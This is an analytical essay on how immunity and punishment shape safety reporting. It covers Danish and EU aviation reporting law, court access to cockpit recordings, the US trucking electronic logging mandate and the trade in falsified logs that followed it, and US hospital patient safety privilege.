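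In May 2001, the Danish parliament unanimously passed a law that requires air traffic controllers, pilots and mechanics to report certain events within 72 hours or risk a fine. In return, they are immune from prosecution and discipline over the events they report, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also keeps the reports from the press and makes it an offence to reveal who wrote them. These details come from an account by Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's controllers, in *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance from Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL.

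The Global Aviation Information Network guide describes a narrower immunity that rules out only action based on the report's contents, and warns that reporting may still have consequences.

The law also deals with the US Airways pilots' worry that someone else might report them. If a Danish pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller stays protected by reporting it too.

### What the Danish counts show

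Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But controllers now had to report many more kinds of event, so Naviair warns against comparing the two yearly totals.

It recommends comparing losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers had to report these under both systems, but reports rose from about 15 a year before the law to 40 to 50 a year two years after it took effect. Such events are unlikely to have tripled so quickly, so controllers had probably been hiding many of them. The increase suggests that people disclose more when they have less to fear, and it is better evidence of this than the Shanghai figures because these were the events for which the authorities had punished controllers.

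However, the figures do not isolate the effect of immunity. Under the law, controllers could also be fined for not reporting, and Naviair briefed every controller, introduced electronic reporting and set up an investigation department that shared its findings with the controllers who had filed reports. The figures also do not show how many losses of separation still went unreported. Naviair's investigators used radar recordings to study reported cases, and searching the same recordings for unreported cases could have provided an independent count.

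Pilots also filed more reports, an increase of more than 75% according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference. The regulator received 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002. Many described situations that could have put an aircraft or vehicle in another's path on a runway, and the regulator and service providers acted on that risk. Neither account measures whether flying became safer.

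The law required the regulator to publish statistics without names. After the first release, most of the media reported on how unsafe Danish aviation appeared. Naviair warned that the safest companies may at first look the most dangerous because they collect more reports.

Dekker and Laursen write that every system that switched to confidential reporting saw a huge increase in reports. They cite several accounts, including one by Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, so their generalisation is partly based on these same Danish figures.

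### One hard landing under the EU regulation

The EU's 2014 regulation on occurrence reporting has applied since November 2015. Like the Danish law, it requires people to report and protects those who do, but it leaves them more exposed to criminal prosecution.

Suppose a co-pilot at an EU airline lands very hard. The regulation requires reports of events that may pose a significant safety risk, including landing and fuel problems, near collisions and technical defects. The captain must report this landing, even though the co-pilot was flying.

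| Step | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report the landing to the airline | Captain | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Report it to the national authority | Airline | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Send the authority a preliminary analysis and planned action, if there is a safety risk | Airline | 30 days after the captain's report |
| Send the final analysis, where required | Airline | Normally three months after the captain's report |
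| Copy the report to the European database | National authority | 30 days after entering it in the national database |

Under these rules, the 72 hours for reporting a hard landing start only when the captain realises how hard it was. For the Manchester pilots, that would probably have been when someone showed them the load report.

The airline must appoint people to handle reports independently. Other staff may see the pilots' names only if absolutely necessary to investigate the event, and the names must never enter the national database. But the report must include the date, the place, the aircraft's registration and its call sign. Anyone with those details and the airline's roster could work out who was flying. The regulation calls such a report "disidentified" and uses "anonymisation" only for removing every detail that could reveal a person's identity, including the name of the airline.

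#### Who may do what with the report

The airline may not penalise either pilot on the basis of the captain's report. Anyone who brings disciplinary or administrative proceedings anyway may not use the report against the pilots. The state also may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that it learned of only through the report, although national criminal law can override this.

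The state may still take any action needed to maintain or improve safety. The regulator could presumably suspend the co-pilot's licence until he had retrained, as long as it did so for safety and not as punishment. The FAA dropped a similar distinction from its 2001 rule.

The pilots lose their protection for wilful misconduct. They also lose it for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care the situation plainly required, if that failure caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. A co-pilot who misjudged his flare clearly would not meet these conditions, but a captain who ignored repeated warnings and forced a landing might.

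As in the American rules, a deliberate shortcut is harder to classify. Suppose the captain knowingly flew the approach slightly too fast to make up time, believing it was harmless. Under the regulation's definition of just culture, "wilful violations" are not tolerated, and this was one. But the clause that removes protection refers to "wilful misconduct", which sounds more serious. The regulation defines neither term, so a captain deciding whether to admit the shortcut would have to guess how others would read them.

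The regulation's preamble states that people who intentionally fail to report an event they had a duty to report should lose their protection and face penalties, even if someone else's report mentions them. Each airline must consult staff representatives and adopt internal just-culture rules, and each country must appoint a body that staff can complain to.

### Flight data and the agreement with pilots

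The ban on penalties by employers covers information that a reporter supplied. If an airline learned of the hard landing only from its flight data, it would not be relying on the captain's report, so pilots need separate protection for automatically recorded data.

EU law requires airlines to monitor flight data from aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg. The same rule requires the monitoring programme to be "non-punitive" and to protect the source of the data. US law imposes neither duty on airlines.

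European airlines also sign agreements with their pilots. The agreement should specify who can see the data, how the airline will contact crews, how long it will keep the data, and when it may order training or withdraw confidentiality. EOFDM's *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015), a guide from a voluntary forum of European airlines, explains how to write these agreements.

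The guide suggests a way to notice when the same pilot keeps making the same mistake. The software gives each pilot a code number. If one number keeps appearing with hard landings, the airline follows an agreed procedure to identify the pilot and arrange training. If the training does not work, the confidential records go to the head of crew training.

European guidance allows a pilot to lose confidentiality for "gross negligence or significant continuing safety concern", so this can happen to a pilot who has not been reckless. A conscientious pilot who cannot stop landing hard may well be a continuing concern. EOFDM wants each agreement to list the circumstances in which protection ends and the discipline that could follow. IFALPA's template does not do this.

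#### Rules against recording less

An airline could keep every promise in its agreement and still learn little if its recorders were broken or it deleted data too soon. *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), addresses this with new standards that will apply from 1 January 2028. Meeting these standards is the usual way to comply with the law, but an airline can propose another.

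According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), airlines should collect data from a minimum share of their flights. If they stop receiving data from an aircraft, they should notice within 22 days or 10 flights and fix the problem within 120 days. They should keep 80% of their flight data for two years, with an allowance for airlines that change software or supplier. Keeping data that long helps analysts see trends and seasonal effects, but it also leaves more data for a prosecutor or claimant to request.

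EASA refused to apply the new standards to airlines that monitor smaller aircraft voluntarily, because the extra demands might discourage some from starting. It can set minimum standards for airlines that must keep records, but those keeping them voluntarily could respond by keeping none.

### When prosecutors step in

An employer's or regulator's promise does not bind a prosecutor. A EUROCONTROL task force concluded in 2005 that many legislators did not understand the need for a just culture, and that national judicial systems therefore did not accept it. The EU regulation still leaves criminal law to each country. It requires safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the continued supply of safety information, but does not specify what that balance should be. Countries may extend protection to criminal and civil cases.

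The Dutch prosecution that Dekker linked to a 50% fall in incident reports shows that an incident may lead to criminal charges even when nobody is hurt. In December 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned their take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead. Prosecutors charged three people working in the control tower, one of them a trainee.

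Dutch aviation law forbids anyone to provide air traffic services in a way that endangers, or could endanger, people or property. A controller who clears an aircraft to take off while another is crossing the runway breaks this law, even by honest mistake. In 2001 a court convicted two of the three and imposed small fines. The following year an appeal court also ruled that the law had been broken, but it imposed no punishment. If this case caused the fall in reports, controllers were reacting more to the prospect of years in court than to the sentence.

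The EU regulation might not have prevented the case. It restricts proceedings over breaches that the state discovers only through a report, and the Delta crew had seen this breach themselves. Even if the restriction had applied, the exception for national criminal law could still have allowed a prosecution.

### Canadian courts and cockpit recordings

Under ICAO's Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigations, states should not release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation. The exception is when a judicial authority decides that disclosure outweighs the harm it may do to the current investigation or future ones. Canada applies a similar test to cockpit recordings. A judge listens to the recording in private, hears from the Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and then decides whether the interests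 of justice outweigh the recording's legal privilege.

In August 2005 an Air France jet overran a runway in Toronto and burned, but all 309 people on board escaped. In the lawsuits that followed, an Ontario judge ordered the release of the cockpit recording to the parties, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2010 in *Société Air France v. Greater Toronto Airports Authority*. The judge found the recording relevant and reliable. He rejected the argument that disclosure would make pilots talk less, reasoning that pilots have to talk to fly safely and are unlikely to risk their own lives because a court might later hear the recording.

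The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar order in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022). An Air Canada jet had come down short of the runway at Halifax during a snowstorm in March 2015, and passengers had sued the airline, the airport authority and others. The airport authority asked for the recording. A Nova Scotia judge listened to it, decided that it would help establish what had happened in the cockpit, including parts the pilots could not remember, and ordered its release to the parties under restrictions. A majority of the Supreme Court upheld the order, holding that the privilege was important but not absolute and that the judge had weighed it properly.

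Under Canadian law, even after a court has released a recording, nobody may use it against crew members in disciplinary or legal proceedings. The Halifax recording could therefore help a court decide what the airline or airport owed the passengers, but it could not be used as evidence against the pilots personally.

### Should the courts get the records?

Without the records, an injured passenger usually has no way to find out what went wrong. The airline, the manufacturer and the airport hold the technical evidence, and official investigators do not decide who should pay. If the law kept the records secret, the passenger's case would depend on what the defendants chose to disclose. The preamble to the EU regulation partly reflects this argument by leaving the right to bring civil claims to national law.

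A court without the record may also reach the wrong conclusion. In the Manchester case, a judge who had only the captain's testimony would have been wrong about whether the captain moved his sidestick. Keeping records secret can hurt the accused as well as the accuser. The airline in the Altenrhein case used recorded data to defend itself, and the Halifax airport wanted the cockpit recording because passengers were suing it. A controller facing a criminal charge might need a colleague's report to show that managers had known about a confusing procedure for months.

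Disclosure can also expose an organisation that collected warnings and ignored them, as the people suing Comair alleged it had. If only the industry and its regulator can read the reports, the public has to trust that they acted on the warnings.

Opponents of disclosure point out that a judge sees the people in one case but not the passengers whom future reports might protect. Extra evidence is clearly useful to an injured passenger, while any harm comes later, when people don't file reports they otherwise would have. FlightGlobal warns that controllers who fear prosecution will not report their mistakes, even where a reporting system exists.

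A balancing test also gives pilots and controllers little reassurance when they need it, because they have to decide what to say or write before they know whether there will be an accident, who will sue or which judge will hear the case. A promise that a judge may set aside reassures them less than a firm one, even if judges seldom do so.

The Canadian courts had a good answer to the concern that disclosing cockpit recordings would discourage pilots from talking, because pilots cannot fly an airliner together in silence. But pilots can switch a recorder off, as some did in New Zealand. The courts' answer is much weaker for voluntary reports, since a controller who writes nothing is in no immediate danger. The case for giving courts access is therefore stronger for automatic records than for voluntary reports, especially if the law also bars using those records against the people recorded.

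### Do European staff trust the protections?

In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84% said they trusted their airline's just culture, compared with 57% in an earlier survey of pilots based in Australia. A third of the European pilots said they had failed to report safety information to their airline or had reported less than they should have, compared with 53% of the Australians.

European law requires just culture and Australian law did not, which may explain some of the difference. But the surveys cannot show this, because the two groups also have different airlines and regulators. Trust does not guarantee full reporting either. Only 16% of the European pilots did not say they trusted their airline, so at least 17% both trusted it and had held something back. Some of them may have thought the event too minor or the form too long, and immunity does not solve those problems.

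The EU regulation requires each country to report to the European Commission on how it protects reporters. The first reports were due in May 2019 and the second in May 2024. EASA's 2025 review of flight data monitoring addressed trust only indirectly. One comment proposed letting an airline that could not reach an agreement with its pilots adopt a confidentiality procedure with only management's approval. EASA kept the requirement for an agreement, noting that in more than ten years it had heard of very few difficulties in reaching one.

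That is some evidence that airlines and pilots can agree on terms, but not that pilots believe the terms will be honoured. Many of the pilots Lowe and colleagues surveyed feared discipline despite strong formal protections. EASA also heard that crews' identities cannot be kept confidential at small airlines, because everyone involved in operations inevitably has access to identified data. It replied that even small airlines should restrict access to authorised people. Under its new standards, airlines' internal compliance checks will also cover the procedure for protecting crews' identities.

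## US truck driving logs: a record made for enforcement

US law requires truck drivers to record their hours so that inspectors can catch and penalise those who drive too long, whereas European law requires airlines to keep flight data monitoring non-punitive.

A driver may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take at least 10 hours off. These limits are meant to prevent crashes caused by tiredness, but they control tiredness only roughly. Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) explains that nobody can test a driver for fatigue as the police test for alcohol, so regulators limit hours instead. They cannot ensure that drivers sleep in their time off. Before a fatal truck crash in New Jersey in 2014, the driver had spent 12 hours in his own car getting to work, and those hours did not count as part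 of his working day.

For decades drivers wrote their hours in paper logbooks, and an inspector who doubted an entry had to find evidence that contradicted it. Trucking firms pay many drivers by the mile, so some drove past the legal limit on hours to earn more. Others said they had to exceed the limit to meet dispatchers' schedules.

In 2012 Congress ordered trucks to carry electronic logging devices (ELDs), which connect to the engine, record driving time and send it to roadside inspectors. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, applied the requirement from 18 December 2017 and began enforcing it strictly on 1 April 2018.

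### What the device records, and who may use it

An ELD automatically switches to "driving" when the truck moves. It cannot detect whether the driver of a parked truck is asleep or unloading cargo, so the driver enters those hours by hand. It also depends on the driver logging in under the right name.

Federal regulations allow drivers to correct their logs. A driver who forgot to switch to off-duty status before a meal can change the entry and add a note explaining why. The trucking firm can propose a change, but the driver has to approve it, and the device must keep the original entry. Nobody may shorten the driving time that the device recorded, with narrow exceptions such as correcting which of two team drivers was at the wheel.

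Congress also restricted the government's use of the data. The Transportation Department may use them only to enforce its trucking safety and related rules, and must ensure that its enforcement officers use them only to check compliance with the hours limits. These restrictions protect drivers' privacy, since the police could otherwise use the logs to follow people around the country. They are nearly the opposite of the FAA's rule, which keeps flight data out of most enforcement. Read literally, the trucking statute leaves the department little room to study the logs to find out why drivers run late or get tired.

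The statute does not restrict trucking firms, but a separate regulation forbids them to use ELD data to harass drivers. Harassment means an action that the firm knows, or should know, would lead a driver to break the hours rules or to drive while ill or exhausted. A firm would break this regulation if its dispatcher saw that a driver had three legal hours left and ordered her back on the road after she had said she was too tired. It probably would not break the regulation by firing her for being slow.

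Firms that had to buy the equipment can also use it as a base for monitoring drivers much more than the law requires. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the mandate to an order that everyone carry a phone, which in practice means a smartphone with a camera and location tracking.

### Fewer hours violations, but no fewer crashes

The government predicted in 2015 that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether the devices had made the roads safer. They used data on about four million roadside inspections and all crashes serious enough to enter federal records between January 2017 and September 2018.

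Many of the largest trucking firms had installed ELDs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these firms as a comparison group. If small firms' violations fell after December 2017 and large firms' did not, the mandate was the likely cause. Bad weather or a busy year for freight should have affected both groups, though perhaps not equally.

The table gives figures from an earlier version of the study. They come from the researchers' article in MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, and from reports by Supply Chain Dive and Land Line (*ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*). A serious violation means a false log, a missing log or driving beyond the hours limit.

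| | Before the mandate | Light enforcement (December 2017 to March 2018) | Strict enforcement (April to September 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found a serious hours violation | 6% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| The same, for drivers who own and run a single truck | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Crashes per week | 1,717 | 1,912 | 1,703 |

Serious violations fell by about 36% at first and by more than half under strict enforcement. The real improvement may have been larger, because inspectors had missed many violations in paper logs. But a driver whose false log convinced the inspector would still count as compliant.

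Press accounts disagree about whether crashes increased. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reported an increase, while *Study*, a report in the trade magazine Overdrive on the earlier version of the research, described crash rates as flat. The weekly crash totals could support either account, because they rose during the period of light enforcement, which was in winter, and then returned almost exactly to their earlier level.

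The researchers found no sign of the promised improvement, concluding in the published paper that small firms' crashes "did not fall relative to large firms, and may have increased". Crashes among single-truck owners were 11.6% higher in 2018 than in the same months of 2017, while those of large firms fell slightly. More small-firm trucks on the road could explain some of that gap, but the researchers' conclusion did not change when they allowed for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers.

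The forecast benefit was also small. At 1,717 a week, crashes would total nearly 90,000 a year, so preventing 1,844 would cut them by about 2%. A study covering five months of strict enforcement could easily miss a change of that size across the industry. The results for small firms are more informative, because nearly all of the benefit should have appeared there and crashes did not fall.

### Racing the clock

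After the mandate, small firms' drivers seem to have followed the hours limits more closely but driven less safely. According to the University of Arkansas, single-truck firms had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. In the unadjusted data, unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 a week to 356 among single-truck firms and by 6.5% among large firms.

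Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a criminology term for when closer monitoring of one offence pushes people into another. Here the second offence, unsafe driving, may be more dangerous, since earlier research had found that it was much more strongly linked to fatal truck crashes than fatigue was.

Delays put pressure on drivers because the 14-hour limit keeps running while they wait. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes Lisa and Lee Schmitt, who drive together and came on duty at 9 a.m. at a supplier in Minnesota to pick up a load of eggs. A trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m. Their 14 hours would still end at 11 p.m., so the wait cut their possible driving time from 11 hours to nine. They reached their destination with time to spare, but the lost hours would have mattered on a longer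 trip. A driver who planned to cover 600 miles in ten hours would have to average about 67 miles per hour instead of 60 to cover the same distance in nine.

Nobody paid the Schmitts for the wait. FreightWaves cites a 2018 federal study that found such delays cost drivers in one large part of the industry between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion a year, and that 15 more minutes of waiting was associated with a 6.2% higher expected crash rate. Before 2018, a driver in this position could have written down a later start. Lee Schmitt admits that this was illegal, but says that "99% of the people would go to bed when they were tired". As a trucker, he has an interest in believing this, but paper logs did allow drivers some judgement. Alex Scott, the study's lead author, thinks nobody should drive for 20 hours, but that drivers should be able to continue for another 15 to 30 minutes to reach a safer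 place to stop.

Some evidence contradicts the speeding result. An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. He attributed it to firms buying systems that report a truck's speed as well as its hours. But the first period includes winter and the second includes summer, and an industry-wide fall could hide a rise among small firms. If his explanation is right, though, it fits the theory of displacement, because drivers made up time by speeding when their employers could see only their hours, and slowed down when their employers could also see their speed.

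The new logs showed how badly the limits suited some kinds of work. Livestock haulers, who carry animals long distances and risk harming them at every stop, objected strongly to the devices even though the limits had not changed. The Congressional Research Service inferred that some operators had been breaking the rule routinely. Congress repeatedly exempted these haulers from using the devices while the regulator considered changing the limits. According to the University of Arkansas account, some firms may also be keeping old trucks to avoid the devices, since the mandate exempts trucks with engines made before 2000.

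A protected record might have helped to correct the limits. If hundreds of drivers overran by 20 minutes at the same place because every parking space nearby was full, a planner would want to know. But each driver who explained the overrun would be admitting a violation, and trucking has no equivalent of an airline's gatekeeper to collect the explanation without the driver's name. Firms could also use the logs to show customers how long they keep drivers waiting and to demand payment for it, but five years after the mandate began, FreightWaves reported that this had not happened.

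### From editing by hand to editing as a service

ELDs made it harder for a driver to falsify a log alone. Drivers and firms that wanted false logs then found other ways to get them.

One way to falsify a log is to use a false driver account. The device detects that the truck is moving but doesn't verify who has logged in, so a driver who has run out of hours can continue under another person's name or an invented one. Another way is to have the device's supplier alter the log remotely. *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* (Lockridge, 2026) lists examples from the FMCSA. Some suppliers allegedly let firms call a support line to erase driving time while the truck was on the road, and some sent false logs to inspectors during an inspection. Others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles per hour. A 650-mile trip that took ten hours at 65 miles per hour would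 appear as five hours at 130, leaving half of the driving time out of the record.

These edits defeat the main safeguard in the regulations because the supplier controls the software that is supposed to preserve the original entry, so the record may look untouched. Jeremy Disbrow, an inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of enforcement officials and industry, described the problem in Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck* (2026). A fuel receipt and a cargo document might put a driver in Fargo, North Dakota, on 1 January, when the log shows the truck in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The inspector can prove the log is false but cannot work out when the driver last slept.

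Such a log can be worse than a dishonest paper one. A driver who wrote down a start time two hours late left most of the day's record roughly correct, but if a supplier moves the whole log by three days, inspectors, crash investigators and researchers cannot use any of it.

The suppliers could do this partly because they certified their own devices. A company declared that its product met the federal requirements, and the FMCSA put the product on a public list. The agency tightened its vetting in December 2025 but did not adopt the full independent certification that Canada uses, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA removes more than a dozen ELDs from registered list*.

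Overdrive magazine's running page *Electronic Logging Devices* summarizes an August 2026 report in which the team behind a banned device described "huge" demand from trucking firms for help in cheating. In November, drivers told the magazine that their employers had coerced them into hauling for 16, 18 or even 22 hours a day. Those drivers did not choose to falsify anything for their own profit. They also faced the penalty at the roadside, where the firm that had bought the service was not present.

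### The 2025 figures and the 2026 crackdown

Inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for false logs in 2025, which made this the second most common driver violation. The figure includes every kind of false entry, and CVSA acknowledges that some come from drivers who misunderstand the rules. The figure also does not show that falsification was increasing. *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders* (Dills, 2026) reports that inspectors were working harder on false logs in 2025 than in earlier years, which would raise the count even if falsification had not increased. The number of undetected falsifications is unknown.

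Since 1 April 2026, inspectors have recorded tampering separately from ordinary false entries, based on whether they can establish roughly when the driver drove and rested. For example, a driver may claim to be using the truck for a personal errand while actually moving the load for three more hours. An inspector can reconstruct that day, and will order the driver off the road until the driver has rested enough to continue legally. If tampering makes the day impossible to reconstruct, the driver must stop for ten hours.

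The separate category should give a better count of tampering, but the ten-hour stop is a weak deterrent. An ordinary false log can lead to a longer stop, so a driver far over the limit might be stopped for less time if nobody can reconstruct the log.

A rough calculation suggests that an owner who drives three illegal hours a day would more than recover the cost of a ten-hour stop in four days. FreightWaves put the average truckload rate at $2.34 a mile. At 60 miles per hour, the illegal hours bring in an extra $421 a day, and the stop costs at most ten hours of driving, or about $1,400. Fuel, fines, lost customers and the risk of a crash make cheating less attractive than this, but few drivers meet an inspector every four days.

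The FMCSA has put more effort into removing the devices. It revoked 38 in 2025, over 80% more than the year before (FreightWaves, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*, 2026). The total since the start of 2025 had reached 79 by 20 May 2026 (CDLLife, *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs*, 2026). It revoked ten more in July, including one from a supplier whose earlier device had let a driver operate for 47 hours before a deadly crash (Overdrive, *ELD registry cleanup*).

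On 12 November 2026 the FMCSA removed 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121 of them, the number some reports give, and suppliers withdrew the other 12 themselves. One of the revoked devices, Forza ELD, returned to the list on 18 November, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026). More than 100 of the other revoked devices were still off the list on 20 November.

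The FMCSA usually cites a failure to meet minimum requirements and gives no details, so removal does not prove that a supplier helped anyone to cheat. The agency restores a device once the supplier has fixed the faults. Removal also does not always solve the problem. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens of listed devices may run on the same software, so a firm that loses one brand might buy much the same product under another name. By Overdrive's count, makers of several devices accounted for 56% of the year's revocations. Firms have 60 days to replace a revoked device, and some drivers go back to paper until then.

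A CVSA study published in December found that firms cited for tampering had a crash rate nearly 56% higher (reported in Garner-Bunch, 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*). Exhausted drivers probably account for part of the difference. But a firm that buys false logs may also neglect its brakes, hire inexperienced drivers and set impossible schedules, and its trucks would then crash more often even if its logs were accurate. The study is therefore more useful for choosing which firms to inspect than for measuring the effect of tampering.

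### What the industry wants instead

Airline unions fought to keep flight data away from the regulator. In trucking, the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which speaks for large carriers, and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) both supported the November removals, according to *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026). A firm that runs its trucks 18 hours a day can undercut one that obeys the law, so honest firms have a commercial reason to want false records found. Pilots have no similar reason, since they lose nothing when another airline's pilot escapes punishment for a hard landing.

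Four days after the removals, the ATA published a plan for reform. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) describes its main elements as independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of suppliers. Independent testing would keep out devices that clearly fail the standard. It would do less about a supplier whose device passes but whose staff later alter logs on request, so the other two elements matter at least as much. An automatic check for trucks logged at 130 miles per hour would be an easy place to start, and regular comparison with fuel receipts would catch logs that someone had shifted by days.

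Other proposals address the reasons drivers cheat. Scott and colleagues suggested more flexible hours, especially for small firms. A large firm can leave a trailer at a warehouse and collect a loaded one, while the owner of a single truck usually has to wait. Zach Meiborg, who runs a large fleet, went further in Overdrive and called for an end to the 11-hour driving limit. Removing the limit would also remove whatever protection it provides.

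### How much of this did punishment cause?

Enforcement achieved its immediate aim, as more drivers had an automatic record of their driving and inspectors found far fewer serious violations. The harms were more unsafe driving among small firms and, later, a trade in false logs. Punishment contributed to both, since a driver with no penalty to fear would have little need to rush to finish within the hours limit or to pay for a false log. Other causes, different for each problem, mattered as much.

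Pay explains most of the speeding. If firms paid drivers for waiting as well as driving, a slow warehouse would cost the firm money and the driver would have less lost pay to make up. Paul Marhoefer, a driver since the 1980s, told FreightWaves that he had received seven raises since the mandate, and that some colleagues earned six figures while running "dead legal". His employer may be unusual, but his case suggests that drivers can earn a living within the hours limit if their pay is good enough.

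Pay also gave drivers a reason to falsify logs long before ELDs existed, but it does not always lead to cheating. Large carriers had very few hours violations before or after the mandate, even though they faced the same penalties and most long-distance drivers are paid by output. These carriers could plan around delays more easily, and they had more to lose if a customer or insurer saw a poor safety record.

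Weak certification explains why the false logs became so convincing. In the earlier example of a firm that must keep records or pay a fine, the firm falsified records whenever this was easy to do and hard to detect. The first ELDs made falsification harder, which is probably why violations fell so sharply in 2018. Suppliers who could approve their own products then made it easy again. With the same penalties and stricter control of suppliers, drivers would still have shared accounts and claimed to rest while they unloaded, but a firm could hardly have ordered a new log by telephone.

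A comparison with Canada could test this. Canadian drivers also work under hours limits, and independent bodies certify their logging devices. If Canadian inspectors found tampering about as often as American ones, certification would matter less than it appears to, and pay and penalties would matter more. None of the American studies or the reports on the crackdown makes that comparison.

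## Hospitals: protected safety analysis beside an open medical record

The same trucking log has to be used both for inspections and for finding out why drivers run late. American law lets a hospital keep separate records for these two purposes. Patients, regulators and courts can obtain the medical record, while the hospital's own analysis of an error can stay private.

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals. It warned that staff would keep hiding errors as long as lawyers could obtain their reports. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which set up a voluntary system for hospitals to send reports and analyses of errors to patient safety organisations. These federally listed bodies look for patterns across many hospitals.

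The Act calls this material "patient safety work product" and makes it privileged. Nobody can obtain it for a civil lawsuit, and licensing boards cannot admit it as evidence. A criminal court can use it only if a judge examines it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017) describes one benefit of such pooling. Researchers studied reports of guidewires that doctors had accidentally left inside patients while inserting catheters, and recommended a change to the device that the manufacturer later adopted.

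### One surgical error in both sets of records

The Daily Business Review (2018) describes a case in which a surgeon at a Florida hospital clipped the wrong duct while removing a gallbladder and did not notice. In such a case, the surgeon's notes, the nurses' entries and later scans all go into the medical record.

*In re BayCare Medical Group* (Brasher, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how BayCare, another Florida hospital group, creates the second record. If the patient complains, staff refer the complaint to a quality care coordinator, who opens a "quality file". The coordinator describes the event, asks department heads whether the surgeon fell below the standard of care, and notes any corrective steps. Serious cases go to the risk department, which reports them to a patient safety organisation and works with it on new procedures.

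Florida also requires hospitals to report certain serious outcomes to the state within 15 days. BayCare writes these reports separately and keeps its copies outside the protected database.

| Record of the clipped duct | Status under the federal Act |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's notes, scans and bills | Not privileged |
| Report to the state | Not privileged, though state law may limit who sees it |
| Quality file with colleagues' opinions | Privileged |
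| Analysis sent to a patient safety organisation | Privileged, including the facts in it |
| What the surgeon and nurses remember | Not privileged, so lawyers can question them |

The surgeon's employer can still read the quality file. Under the federal rule that implements the Act, a hospital may use protected material internally for any purpose, including discipline. The Act forbids a hospital from dismissing staff, or refusing to promote them, for reporting something in good faith. Read literally, that protects a nurse from punishment for reporting an error but not for making it. ASAP gives airline staff more protection from their employers.

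### Where the line falls

Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, and her family sued Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville for negligence. They asked for its records of adverse incidents, including those involving other patients. Florida voters had created a right to such records in 2004, when more than 80% approved a constitutional amendment known as Amendment 7.

The hospital handed over reports required by state law and two internal reports about Charles. It withheld its other internal incident reports, which staff had entered into the protected system on the understanding that they were confidential.

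A state appeal court held that the reports were privileged because the hospital kept them only in the protected system. The Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2017. It reasoned that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports, wherever the hospital stored them, because state law required hospitals to create and keep these reports and entitled patients to see them.

Under the first test, a hospital could decide what patients may see by choosing where to file it, and under the second, any state could defeat the federal privilege by passing a law that opened hospital records.

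Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida asked the US Supreme Court to step in, predicting that Florida's reporting system would "atrophy and ultimately disappear". The Supreme Court declined in October 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*. The prediction was at least too sweeping, since BayCare was still writing quality files and reporting to a patient safety organisation years later. BayCare's staff may have written more guardedly than before, but the court's description of BayCare's procedures would not show that.

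The federal health department had already tried to clarify the line between protected and open records in guidance issued in May 2016, because some hospitals were abusing the privilege. According to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements*, some kept patient records only in the protected system and refused to release them. Others destroyed the originals of legally required records and then claimed that the remaining copies were privileged. In these cases the hospital manipulated the record, and a doctor or nurse who had written an honest report could do little about it.

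Under the guidance, a record that a hospital makes to meet a legal requirement is not privileged, even if the hospital also sends it to a patient safety organisation. The department suggested keeping protected analysis and required records in two systems, which can mean doing similar work twice. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the implementing rule published in the Federal Register, had already stated that doing protected analysis does not excuse a hospital from similar work that other laws require.

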